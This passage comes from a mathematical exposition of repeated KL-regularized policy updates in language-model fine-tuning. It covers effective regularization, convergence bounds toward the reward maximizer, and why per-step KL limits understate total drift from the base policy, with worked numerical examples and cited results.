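| k | 0.341 | 0.193 | 0 |
| k² | 0.645 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| 2^(k−1) (doubling) | 0.5005 | 0.5000 | 0.5 |

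If the coefficient doubles every round, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never reaches 2, so β_eff stays above half the initial coefficient. In the running example, the policy would approach the row for K = 2 but never pass it, and C would never rise above 0.012. The reference still resets after every round, and every round still moves the policy toward higher reward, but the moves shrink quickly enough that their total stays finite.

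A coefficient that grows in proportion to the round number is a borderline case. The sum of its reciprocals diverges, so the policy converges to the greedy maximizer in the limit. But if β_k = k, matching ten rounds at a constant β = 1 takes more than 12,000 rounds, which an actual run is unlikely to reach. For a finite run, it is more useful to compute the sum than to check whether it diverges.

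Rescaling the rewards can change the coefficient even if β is fixed. *Towards Better Training Signal* writes the update with advantages in place of rewards. This leaves the update unchanged because an advantage is just the reward minus the policy's average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards among the sampled responses to a prompt, which rescales them. If σ_k is the standard deviation at the start of round k and stays fixed throughout the round, the round's true coefficient is β σ_k.

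In the running example, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.30 under the base policy, so the first round with normalized rewards would have the same effect as 3.3 rounds with raw rewards. Under the policy in the K = 20 row, the standard deviation is 0.033, so the next round would have the same effect as about 30. Normalization therefore weakens the regularization fastest when the policy is already concentrated. It also gives every prompt its own effective coefficient.

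### When the reward changes between rounds

Some chains optimize a different reward in each round, for instance because the developers retrain the reward model. Write r_k for the reward in round k. The substitution works as before and gives

π_K ∝ π_0 exp(r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2 + … + r_K/β_K).

This is still a single update from π_0, with coefficient β_eff and a reward that averages the r_k with weights proportional to 1/β_k. When all the coefficients equal β, the result is one update on the sum of the rewards with coefficient β, or equivalently one update on their plain average with coefficient β/K. The first description can make a chain sound more strongly regularized than it is.

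Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, derive this sum for a method that trains models to answer questions about images. The method applies DPO-style losses to preference pairs in three stages of increasing difficulty and resets the reference after each stage. A stage's implicit reward is the reward that would make its resulting policy optimal. They conclude that the final policy approximates the optimum for the sum of these rewards. With their β of 0.1, the KL coefficient is 0.1/3, or about 0.033, when the reward is the average across stages.

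Because the sum is the same in any order, going from hard to easy would produce the same model as going from easy to hard if each stage had a fixed implicit reward and training solved every stage exactly. Any benefit from the curriculum must therefore come from how real training departs from the exact formula. Li, Yan and colleagues give roughly this justification, arguing that the stages break one difficult optimization into manageable steps.

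Errors in the rewards add up too, and how quickly depends on whether they are independent. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard and colleagues, 2020) analyzes chains in tasks with many successive decisions, where an estimate of each action's long-run value replaces the reward and changes from round to round. The paper shows that penalizing KL from the previous policy implicitly averages these estimates. The resulting performance bound depends on the size of the averaged error, in which independent errors with mean zero tend to cancel. The bound assumes that the policy step is exact and only the estimates are wrong.

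In the running example, suppose B and C are equally good and the proxy's gap of 0.5 between them is an error. If every round repeats the error, the gap grows to 5 after ten rounds at β = 1, which multiplies C's odds against B by exp(5), or about 148. If each round instead makes an independent error in the gap, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the total after ten rounds has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √10 = 1.58, so the odds typically change by a factor of up to about 5 in either direction.

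Even independent errors keep affecting the policy. The average error shrinks like 1/√K, but the effective coefficient shrinks like 1/K, so the error's total effect on the log-odds grows like √K. This hardly matters when two responses differ in quality, because the effect of the true difference grows faster, like K. But if they are equally good, the chain will eventually favor one of them by chance. This doesn't reduce reward, so the performance bound is unaffected, but it makes the policy's responses less varied.

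A reward model that stays fixed throughout the run scores a given response the same way in every round, so none of its errors are independent across rounds. Retraining it on new comparisons makes part of the error independent, but errors from any old comparisons kept in the training set persist, as do errors from any consistent rater preference, such as for long answers. Drawing more responses from the policy in each round reduces sampling noise but not bias in the scores.

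A plain average also gives old estimates as much weight as new ones. Zhu and colleagues note that it is susceptible to outliers, and that practitioners often reduce the weight on some estimates over time, which gives up the theoretical guarantees. In the running example, a bug that scored C at 11.5 in the first round would add 10 to its log-odds against both other responses. Correct scores in later rounds would add their usual amounts without removing any of the 10. The split penalty of He and colleagues would shrink this error, because it keeps a share α of its weight on the base policy and so multiplies the accumulated change in log-odds by 1 − α each round. With α = 0.1, about 12% of the bug's effect would remain after 20 further rounds.

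### Counting the same evidence K times

Korbak and colleagues interpret exp(r/β) as the evidence in a Bayesian update. Under this reading, each round in a chain uses the previous round's posterior as its prior, which is normal Bayesian practice when each round brings new evidence. If the reward doesn't change, every round uses the same evidence, and after K rounds the result is π_0 multiplied by the evidence to the power K.

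For example, suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a positive test result is ten times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 9%, and three independent positive results would raise it to 91%. A doctor who read the same result three times and updated each time would mistakenly arrive at 91%, even though that one result justifies only 9%.

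For a reward model trained on human comparisons, we can translate the exponent back into human judgments. Under the usual (Bradley–Terry) model, people prefer the higher-scoring of two responses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward gap. The gap of 0.5 between C and B corresponds to 62%, a mild preference. After ten rounds at β = 1, the policy has shifted as far as one round would shift it if the gap were 5, which corresponds to 99.3%, a much stronger preference than the raters expressed.

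This overcounting is an error only if β was the right weight for the evidence, which the mathematics doesn't require. Developers usually choose β by trial and error, and ten rounds at β = 1 are a valid way to get a coefficient of 0.1. The overcounting becomes a mistake when someone chooses β to reflect how much the reward deserves trust and then resets the reference for an unrelated reason, such as faster training.

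DPO shows the mechanism in a single preference pair. The pair's gradient has a weight of 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is β times the amount by which the policy's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses exceeds the reference's. Li, Yan and colleagues point out that this gradient vanishes when m becomes large, and they propose resetting the reference as a remedy. At m = 4 the weight is 0.018. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns m to zero and the weight to 0.5, about 28 times as much. If the next round uses the same pairs, they can push the policy just as far again. Li, Yan and colleagues use different pairs at each stage, so their chain is more plausibly accumulating new evidence than one that reuses the same data.

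### Least divergence for the reward obtained

Although the chain overcounts the evidence, every π_K is still the policy with the least KL divergence from π_0 among all policies with the same expected reward.

This follows from the identity behind the single-round solution: a policy π falls short of the best objective value by β KL(π||π_new). Huang and colleagues use it to measure how well training has solved a round. Since π_K is the optimum of one update from π_0 with coefficient β_eff, we can apply the identity to that update. If π has the same expected reward as π_K, the reward terms cancel, and dividing by β_eff leaves

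KL(π||π_0) = KL(π_K||π_0) + KL(π||π_K).

The last term is positive unless π and π_K are the same policy, so every alternative with that reward lies further from the base.

In the running example, π_2 has an expected reward of 0.461 and a divergence from the base policy, π_0, of 0.421 nats. Moving probability from A to B while leaving C at 0.001 can give the same reward, but with a divergence of 0.430 nats. Leaving B at 0.099 and raising only C, to 0.241, gives a divergence of 1.120 nats. The exact update finds the mixture with the smallest divergence from π_0 for that reward, even though the second round does not use π_0.

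When the reward changes between rounds, the property holds for the weighted average of the rewards, but generally not for the latest reward alone. It also requires that each round be solved exactly. Approximate training can produce a policy that is further from the base than necessary to achieve its reward.

If the reward function stays the same across rounds, the chain therefore passes through the same policies that single updates from π_0 would produce with coefficients β, β/2, β/3 and so on. Both sets of policies lie on the same curve of expected reward against divergence from the base policy, and ten rounds at β = 1 give the same final policy as one round at β = 0.1. However, the guarantee only compares policies with equal reward, so it doesn't limit how far along the curve the chain goes.

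## Estimating how close the policy is to the pure reward maximizer

As the number of rounds K grows, the chained update's effective coefficient β/K falls toward zero and the policy approaches a greedy maximizer. The policy gets there in fewer rounds when the best responses earn much more reward than the others, and when the base policy already produces one of the best responses often.

### The policy at the end of the chain

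Let r\* be the highest reward among the responses that the base policy can produce, and let p_0 be the base policy's total probability of the responses with that reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the K-round formula by exp(K r\*/β) gives

π_K(y) = π_0(y) exp(−K(r\* − r(y))/β) / S_K,

where S_K is the sum of the numerators over all responses. For a response with the highest reward, the exponent is zero and the numerator stays at π_0(y). Every other numerator shrinks toward zero, so S_K approaches p_0. The limit is therefore

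π\*(y) = π_0(y)/p_0 for the highest-reward responses, and zero for the rest.

π\* is the base policy conditioned on the highest-reward responses. Sampling from the base policy until a response has the highest possible reward, then keeping only that response, gives exactly this distribution. In the running example, only C has the highest reward, so π\* always gives C.

The base policy determines how tied responses share the probability. Suppose a fourth response D also has reward 1.5, with a base probability of 0.0005. C is then twice as likely as D in every round, and in the limit C gets two thirds of the probability and D one third. Ties are common when a mechanical check gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The chain then converges to the base policy conditioned on being correct, which keeps the base policy's variety among correct answers. The collapse onto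 a single text that Korbak and colleagues describe happens only when the reward has a unique maximum, for example when a reward model scores every text slightly differently.

A very small difference in reward can completely change the limit but have little effect in a run of ordinary length. If D's reward were 1.501, the limit would put all the probability on D. With β = 1, however, each round would multiply D's odds against C by only exp(0.001), so D wouldn't overtake C until round 694.

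The base policy also determines which responses are available, because a response with zero probability stays at zero. In theory this rarely excludes anything, since a language model gives almost every text a positive probability. In practice, the optimizer learns from samples, and finding one of the best responses takes an average of 1/p_0 draws from the base policy, or 1,000 draws for C. If p_0 were one in a billion, training would probably never encounter a best response, and the exact formula would predict the result poorly.

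### How fast lower-reward responses disappear

If a response's reward is Δ below the maximum, K rounds multiply its odds against any one of the best responses by exp(−KΔ/β).

In the running example with β = 1, each round divides A's odds against C by exp(1.5) but B's by only exp(0.5), so B determines how long the chain takes to reach C.

To find the number of rounds until C has a probability of 99%, we can ignore A. The odds of C against B must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, and each round adds 0.5 to the log odds, so it takes 18.4 rounds. C therefore passes 99% in round 19.

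With many responses, let Δ be the gap between the highest reward and the second highest. The combined odds of all the lower-reward responses are then at most

((1 − p_0)/p_0) × exp(−KΔ/β).

The best responses are therefore certain to have a total probability of at least 1 − ε once K reaches

(β/Δ) × [log((1 − p_0)/p_0) + log((1 − ε)/ε)].

For C and ε = 1%, this gives about 23 rounds instead of 18.4, because it replaces A's reward with B's higher reward.

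The formula is exact when rewards are only 0 or 1, because every wrong answer then has the same gap. Suppose the base policy answers a math problem correctly 1% of the time and β = 1. The formula gives 9.2 rounds to reach 99%, so the chain gets there in round 10. If the base policy were correct once in 10,000 tries, the chain would need 13.8 rounds. A hundredfold drop in the initial success rate adds fewer than five rounds because the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of p_0. With β = 0.1, a single exact round takes the success rate from 1% to over 99%.

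This method is less useful for reward models, whose scores are nearly continuous. The second-best response may score only 0.0001 below the best. The formula then gives a huge number of rounds, even though the policy obtains almost the maximum reward much earlier.

As an idealized case, suppose that the shortfall from the maximum reward under the base policy follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. With β = 1, multiplying that distribution by the chain's exponential factor after K rounds and normalizing gives another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1 + K). The average shortfall is 0.091 after 10 rounds and 0.048 after 20. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the gap, which is much slower than exponential decay. Responses far below the maximum still become rare quickly, but there are always others just below the maximum that gain probability.

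### A bound that needs no reward gap

Huang and colleagues prove a bound that holds however close together the rewards are. Let J_k be the expected reward after k rounds. Then

r\* − J_K ≤ β log(1/p_0)/K.

Their proof tracks p_k, the total probability of the best responses after k rounds. Write Z_k for the average of exp(r/β) under π_k. Round k + 1 multiplies the probability of every best response by exp(r\*/β)/Z_k, so

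log(p_{k+1}/p_k) = r\*/β − log Z_k.

The same Z_k appears in the size of the round. Averaging log(π_{k+1}/π_k) over responses from the new policy gives

KL(π_{k+1}||π_k) = J_{k+1}/β − log Z_k.

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels Z_k and leaves

(r\* − J_{k+1})/β = log(p_{k+1}/p_k) − KL(π_{k+1}||π_k).

Since the KL divergence is never negative, dropping it gives

(r\* − J_{k+1})/β ≤ log p_{k+1} − log p_k.

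If the policy's reward is still far below the maximum after a round, that round must have raised the log-probability of the best responses by a lot. This can't happen forever, because a probability can't exceed 1.

The next step is to add up this inequality over all K rounds. Every intermediate log p_k appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes" and only the first and last terms remain:

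[(r\* − J_1) + (r\* − J_2) + … + (r\* − J_K)]/β ≤ log p_K − log p_0 ≤ log(1/p_0).

Finally, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. Staying at π_k would incur no KL penalty and would score J_k on the round's objective. The optimum π_{k+1} scores at least J_k even after its penalty is subtracted, so J_{k+1} is at least J_k. The last gap in the sum is therefore the smallest, and K times that gap is at most the whole sum. Multiplying by β and dividing by K gives the bound.

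For C, log(1/p_0) is 6.91. The table compares the bound with the actual gap in the running example with β = 1. The last column gives KL(π\*||π_K), which measures how far the policy is from the limit.

| Rounds K | Bound on the reward gap | Actual gap | Distance to π\*, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.40 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 1.26 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 1.04 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 2.26 |
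| 10 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The bound is not useful until round 5 because it exceeds the base policy's initial gap. Between rounds 10 and 20, the bound halves, while the actual gap shrinks by a factor of about 90.

Most of the bound's inaccuracy at K = 10 comes from treating all ten gaps as though they were as small as the last one. The ten gaps sum to 5.80 nats, but ten times the last gap is only 2.00. The rest of the full 6.91 nats consists of 0.60 from the KL terms that the proof drops and 0.51 because C's probability is still below 1.

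When there are many prompts, the bound on the average gap uses the average of log(1/p_0) over prompts. Huang and colleagues also give a looser bound, which uses the logarithm of the average of 1/p_0 and can be much larger. For example, if there are two prompts and the base policy produces a best response half the time on one and once in a million tries on the other, the first bound is 7.3β/K and the second is 13.1β/K.

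### Estimating the reward without knowing the maximum

The bound requires r\* and p_0, but for a reward model we usually know neither, because the highest-scoring text may never have appeared in a sample. The equivalence between the chain and a single update gives a version of the bound that we can estimate.

Since π_K is the optimum of one update from π_0 with coefficient β/K, it scores at least as well on that objective as any other policy q. Therefore

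J_K ≥ J(q) − (β/K) KL(q||π_0).

Choosing q = π\* gives the bound of Huang and colleagues again, because KL(π\*||π_0) = log(1/p_0). But we can also choose q to be the base policy conditioned on its top 1% of responses by reward. Its divergence from π_0 is log 100, or 4.6 nats, so

J_K ≥ (average reward of the base policy's top 1%) − 4.6β/K.

A few thousand scored base responses are enough to estimate the right-hand side for a prompt. With β = 0.1 and ten exact rounds, the last term is 0.046, so the chain's expected reward is at most 0.046 below the average reward of the top 1% of base responses, and may be well above that average. For the top 10%, the factor 4.6 becomes 2.3. If β varied between rounds, the effective coefficient replaces β/K.

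In the running example, B and C make up the top 10% and have an average reward of 1.005. After five rounds, this version of the bound guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.54, while the bound based on C alone guarantees only 0.12. The actual expected reward is 1.00.

These lower bounds on reward can show that a chain has optimized the reward very hard, but not that it still has some regularization left. For that we need an upper bound on how quickly the best responses can gain probability, which we can get from the first equation of the proof. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z_k is at least J_k/β, which is at least J_0/β. The log-probability of the best responses therefore rises by at most (r\* − J_0)/β per round.

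C starts at log-probability −6.91 and needs to gain 6.21 to reach 50%. It can gain at most 1.40 per round, so it can't reach 50% before round 5. It gets there in round 10 because the rise in the average reward slows its growth. For a base policy that is correct once in 10,000 tries, with β = 1, the same calculation shows that the success rate is still below 50% after eight rounds.

### Why every round moves the policy closer to the limit

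All the distances in the last column of the table come from one simple formula. A round multiplies all the best responses by the same factor, so their shares relative to one another never change. On those responses, π_K(y) equals π\*(y) times p_K, and therefore

KL(π\*||π_K) = log(1/p_K).

The reward of the best responses always exceeds β log Z_k, the threshold for gaining probability, because Z_k is an average of exp(r/β) that includes worse responses. So the distance to π\* falls in every round, and the proof of the bound shows that it falls by at least (r\* − J_{k+1})/β. In the first round of the running example, the distance falls by 1.34 nats, slightly more than the remaining reward gap of 1.26.

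The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. KL(π_K||π\*) is infinite after any finite number of rounds, because π_K still gives A and B some probability and π\* gives them none.

The expected reward can rise even while the best response becomes less likely. This can happen in an ordinary policy gradient method that adjusts a separate score for each response. The gradient for response y is then π(y)(r(y) − J), where J is the current expected reward, so a common response with a good reward can gain much faster than a rare one with the best reward. A KL-regularized round instead adds r(y)/β to the log-probability of every response y, common or rare, before rescaling.

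Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with 102 possible responses. The best has reward 1 and a base probability of 1/16, a second has reward 0.8 and a base probability of 1/3, and the other 100 have reward 0. They ran a chained update with β of about 1.28, exact gradients, and a reset every 100 gradient steps. The expected reward reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps, in the 30th round, as the K-round formula predicts.

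At that point, the effective coefficient is 1.28/30, or about 0.043. Huang and colleagues also trained with a fixed reference and a β of 0.042, which has almost the same optimum. That run needed 7,364 steps, because the best response first lost probability and then took a long time to recover. The two runs were heading for nearly the same policy, but the resets kept the best response common enough to learn from. (Huang and colleagues chose the rewards and probabilities to make this collapse easy to see, so the difference in speed shouldn't be read as typical.)

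### Decisions in sequence

All of these results apply to rounds in which the policy chooses among complete responses. In many tasks, the policy instead makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what it can do next. Theorists describe these tasks in terms of states and actions, and replace the reward with the action value Q(s, a), the expected total future reward after the policy takes action a in state s.

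One round then updates the policy in every state by

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(Q_k(s, a)/β),

where Q_k is the action value under π_k. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, identify this update with the softmax version of the natural policy gradient, a method that underlies TRPO and PPO. After K rounds, the exponent is (Q_0 + Q_1 + … + Q_{K−1})/β. Lin and Zhang (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent*, derive the same sum for the log-odds between two actions, using costs instead of rewards.

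The sum doesn't simplify to K times a fixed reward, because each Q_k depends on the policy that the earlier rounds produced. As a result, the policy can move away from the maximizer before it moves closer. Suppose a task without discounting begins with a choice between left and right, and the base policy takes each half the time. Going right ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going left leads to a second choice, between a good action with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the base policy takes the good action 10% of the time.

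The best plan is to go left and take the good action. But under the base policy, going left is worth only 0.1 on average, so the first round makes going left less likely. With β = 0.1, the best plan's probability falls from 5% to 1.8%. The first round also makes the good action almost certain after going left. Going left is then worth nearly 1, so the second round raises the best plan's probability to 73%. If the first round had optimized over complete plans, it would have raised that probability to 94%.

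Stronger regularization avoids this setback. With β = 1, the best plan gains probability in every round because the policy improves its second choice before shifting much probability away from left.

A 1/K bound also exists for these tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ below 1, *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the gap in value after K rounds is at most

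[β D_0/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)²]/(K + 1).

D_0 is the KL divergence KL(π\*||π_0) in each state, averaged over the states that an optimal policy π\* visits. It replaces the log(1/p_0) used for complete responses, so the bound covers a pretrained base policy as well as a uniform one. The second term doesn't contain β, so even with almost no penalty, one round may not reach the maximizer, because the action values are computed for the old policy. In the left-or-right task, a first round with a tiny β would produce a policy that almost always goes right.

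The bound builds on *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), which found a rate for the natural policy gradient that does not depend on the number of states or actions. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* gives the number of rounds for a gap of ε as 2/((1 − γ)²ε). With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 2,000 rounds. This formula follows from that paper's general bound only if β is at most 1/((1 − γ)D_0). A base policy that rarely takes the optimal actions has a large D_0, so β must be smaller.

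Reducing β during training gives a much faster convergence guarantee. If each round multiplies β by γ, the value gap shrinks geometrically. In the most favorable case, where the starting states follow the long-run distribution of an optimal policy and the initial β is small enough, reaching a gap of 0.1 with γ = 0.9 takes about 53 rounds instead of 2,000. The speedup comes from removing the regularization sooner, and after 53 rounds β is less than 0.4% of its initial value.

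Even a constant β eventually gives geometric convergence. Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2021) prove this for the natural policy gradient in *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm*. Li and Wei show that the value gap in late rounds shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to exp(−KΔ/β), where Δ is now the smallest difference between the best and a worse action value under an optimal policy. This is the same exponential decay as for complete responses, but it starts only once the action values are near their final levels. Lin and Zhang caution that Δ may be very small.

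A policy can converge quickly without approaching the greedy maximizer. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where a regularizer, such as a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, stays in the objective throughout training. The updates also converge geometrically, but to the best policy for the regularized objective. A reward curve that levels off could therefore come from training with or without such a regularizer.

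Even if the value converges, the policy could keep moving among equally good policies. Li and Wei prove that the policy converges to a single optimal policy for any constant β, even when there are several. For KL-regularized updates, their argument uses the exponential decay of the value gap, which makes the gaps sum to a finite total over all rounds. The differences between the action values of two equally good actions then also have a finite sum, so the log-odds of the two actions converge.

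The optimal policy that repeated updates settle on can depend on β. Suppose going right in the earlier task has a reward of 1, which ties with going left and taking the good action. Conditioning the base policy on the two best plans gives odds of 10 to 1 in favor of going right. Rounds that use action values end at about 16 to 1 with β = 1, and at about 8,100 to 1 with β = 0.1. Going left loses probability while the second choice is still poor, and later rounds don't restore it once both plans are worth the same. As β increases, the final odds approach 10 to 1, the result for complete plans.

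## Bounding total drift: why per-step KL limits do not add up

Limiting the size of each step does not by itself limit total drift, the KL divergence of the current policy from the base policy. A chained update can come close to the greedy maximizer through a long series of small steps.

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If KL divergence obeyed it too, K steps of at most δ nats each would leave the policy at most Kδ nats from π_0. For example, limiting each of 100 updates to 0.01 nats would limit the total drift to 1 nat.

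KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the sum of the per-step limits does not bound the total drift. When every round uses the same reward and solves its trust-region update exactly, the total drift is at least the sum of the per-step divergences, and usually several times larger.

### The term that the sum leaves out

Take three policies: a starting policy R, a middle policy Q, and a final policy P. The log-ratios add up exactly for every response:

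log(P/R) = log(P/Q) + log(Q/R).

Averaging over responses drawn from P gives

KL(P||R) = KL(P||Q) + Σ P log(Q/R).

The last sum looks like KL(Q||R), but it averages over P instead of Q. Adding and subtracting KL(Q||R) corrects for this:

KL(P||R) = KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||R) + Σ (P − Q) log(Q/R).

This is the three-point identity, which *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) credits to Chen and Teboulle (1993) and describes as a generalization of the law of cosines. A version holds for every Bregman divergence. Optimization theorists mostly use it to prove convergence. For example, *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) uses it to help measure how much closer one mirror-descent step brings a policy to a comparison policy.

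As in the law of cosines, the last term is positive if the second step continues in roughly the same direction as the first, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if the second step turns back. If P returns all the way to R, the total divergence is zero even though the divergence of each step was positive. So for arbitrary policies, the sum of the steps can be higher or lower than the total.

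A chained update with a fixed reward keeps going in the same direction. After one exact round, log(π_1/π_0) equals r/β minus a constant. The constant drops out of the last term because P and Q both sum to one. For the second round, the term is therefore

(E_new[r] − E_old[r])/β,

where "new" and "old" refer to π_2 and π_1. The expected reward never falls from one exact round to the next, so this term is never negative.

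The same conclusion follows from the three-point descent lemma in *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent* (2024), which covers more cases. Only the first step has to be exact. If the second step reaches any policy with at least as much expected reward, by whatever method, its drift is still at least the sum of the two steps. The lemma also allows the policies to be restricted to a convex set, in which case the identity becomes an inequality in the same direction. (The policies that a neural network can represent generally don't form a convex set.)

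Later rounds have a larger extra term. By the K-round formula, log(π_k/π_0) is k r/β minus a constant, so the identity becomes

KL(π_{k+1}||π_0) = KL(π_k||π_0) + KL(π_{k+1}||π_k) + k(J_{k+1} − J_k)/β,

where J_k is the expected reward after k rounds. The tenth round's gain in reward therefore counts nine times. Adding up all the rounds splits the total drift into the sum of the steps and a reward term. For the running example with β = 1, in nats:

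| Rounds K | Sum of the steps | Reward term | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.70 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3.80 | 4.39 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 6.17 | 6.86 |

(The columns don't always add up exactly because of rounding.) By round 10, the sum understates the drift by a factor of more than seven. As the policy concentrates on C, the steps shrink so quickly that their sum would never exceed 0.70 nats. The drift approaches 6.91 nats, the divergence of the greedy maximizer from the base policy. A monitor that adds up the per-round divergences would eventually report about a tenth of the actual drift.

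### Equal steps give quadratic growth

The extra term also has a form that contains no reward. Since log(π_{k+1}/π_k) is r/β minus a constant,

(J_{k+1} − J_k)/β = KL(π_{k+1}||π_k) + KL(π_k||π_{k+1}).

When a step is small, its KL divergence is nearly the same in both directions. If each step has a divergence of about δ, round k + 1 adds about δ for the step itself and 2kδ for the extra term, or (2k + 1)δ in total. The rounds therefore add about δ, 3δ, 5δ and so on. Since the first K odd numbers sum to K², the total drift after K rounds is about K²δ, compared with the Kδ we would get by adding up the per-step divergences.

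A Gaussian policy follows this law exactly. Suppose the response is a number y, the base policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is y itself. Each round moves the mean up by 1/β and leaves the variance at 1. Two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by m have KL divergence m²/2.

With β = 5, each round moves the mean by 0.2, which is a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the previous policy. Over fifty rounds these divergences sum to 1 nat, but the mean reaches 10, where the divergence from the starting policy is 10²/2 = 50 nats. The total is so much larger because KL divergence here is proportional to the squared distance between the means, and the square of the summed distances is far greater than the sum of their squares.

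Summing the per-step KL divergences would give the right total on average if the steps went in independent random directions. Suppose the response has many coordinates and each round moves the mean by 0.2 in such a direction. Each step still has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, but the movements partly cancel, and the average drift after 50 rounds is 1 nat. Repeatedly optimizing the same reward produces much more drift because it keeps moving the mean in the same direction.

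Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the largest possible drift after two steps when all three distributions are Gaussian. For small steps of ε_1 and ε_2 nats, it is approximately

ε_1 + ε_2 + 2√(ε_1 ε_2) = (√ε_1 + √ε_2)².

For small steps, the square root of the total drift is at most about the sum of the square roots of the per-step KL divergences. This predicts a maximum drift of 0.04 nats for two steps of 0.01 nats, slightly below the true maximum of 0.0428. The worst case occurs when both steps widen the distribution along the same axis without moving its center. The approximation fails for larger steps, and two steps of 1 nat can give a drift of 8.14 nats, compared with the predicted 4.

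Some work on safe reinforcement learning uses bounds of this kind to extend a safety guarantee from one step to several. According to Xiao and colleagues, an earlier method used a bound of about 8ε on the drift from two equal steps of ε, and their result halves this to 4ε. The improved bound is still twice the naive sum of 2ε, and it applies only to Gaussians.

For other policies, adding the square roots of the per-step KLs and squaring the total gives a rough estimate of drift. In the running example, it gives 0.38 nats after two rounds, 2.18 after five and 5.47 after ten, compared with true values of 0.42, 2.14 and 4.39. The estimate is much closer than the plain sum, but it can be too low as well as too high, so it can't serve as a limit.

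### How KL divergence grows in real training runs

The best-known measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They trained GPT-3 models with PPO against a learned reward model, mostly with no KL penalty toward the initial policy. The KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. They attribute this to each step modifying the policy that the previous step produced.

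Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, draws all n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, so divergence does not accumulate from one sample to the next. Gao and colleagues calculate its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Lambert notes that online methods such as PPO produce much more KL divergence than best-of-n.

In the Gaussian example, the expected reward after K rounds is K/β, which equals √(2 × drift), so it rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward also seemed to grow roughly with the square root at high divergences, although a straight line didn't fit the data well. To analyze training in several iterations, they assume that √KL adds up across iterations, which they list among the things that still need checking.

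These runs don't test the formulas directly, because they were not chains of exactly solved KL-regularized rounds. However, Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's objective implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent policy. With good tuning, this penalty makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. A trust region should have this effect, since smaller steps slow the drift but don't limit its total.

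Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty toward the initial policy did not improve the relationship between KL divergence and true quality, which they measured with a larger reward model. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping but warn that the result may depend on their settings. In *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe that the two match exactly when the loss is linear: stopping KL-based mirror descent early and adding an explicit KL penalty produce identical paths. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the chain's equivalence to a single update is an instance of this result.

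More recent results are mixed, and they describe curves without giving a growth law:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC. KL divergence increased almost monotonically within an epoch, while performance tended to fall after the first quarter of the epoch.
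- In *GRPO-λ* (2025), which modifies how GRPO assigns credit to tokens, KL divergence from the reference stayed fairly stable throughout training. The paper attributes this to a cap on negative advantages, which it limits to −0.1.
- *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) compares three versions of GRPO. In the simplest one, KL divergence rose as the model collapsed into very short responses. It stayed almost flat and close to zero in the two stabilized versions, including one whose only reported change was a minimum response length.

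The flat curves show that quadratic growth isn't inevitable when training has other restraints. But a flat curve indicates low drift only if the reference is still the base policy.

### Two small steps can exceed any budget

The K²δ limit suggested by the Gaussian results does not hold for all policies, even with a safety margin, and two steps are enough to show why.

Let the responses be the positive integers, and define three distributions:

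- R is proportional to exp(−n³).
- Q is proportional to exp(−n).
- P is proportional to n⁻³.

Large numbers are extremely rare under R, rare under Q, and fairly common under P. KL(Q||R) depends on the average of n³ under Q, which is finite because exp(−n) shrinks faster than n³ grows, and the divergence is 8.28 nats. KL(P||Q) depends on the average of n under P, which is also finite, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. But KL(P||R) depends on the average of n³ under P. Each term of that average is the same positive constant, because n³ × n⁻³ = 1, so the sum over all integers is infinite, and so is KL(P||R).

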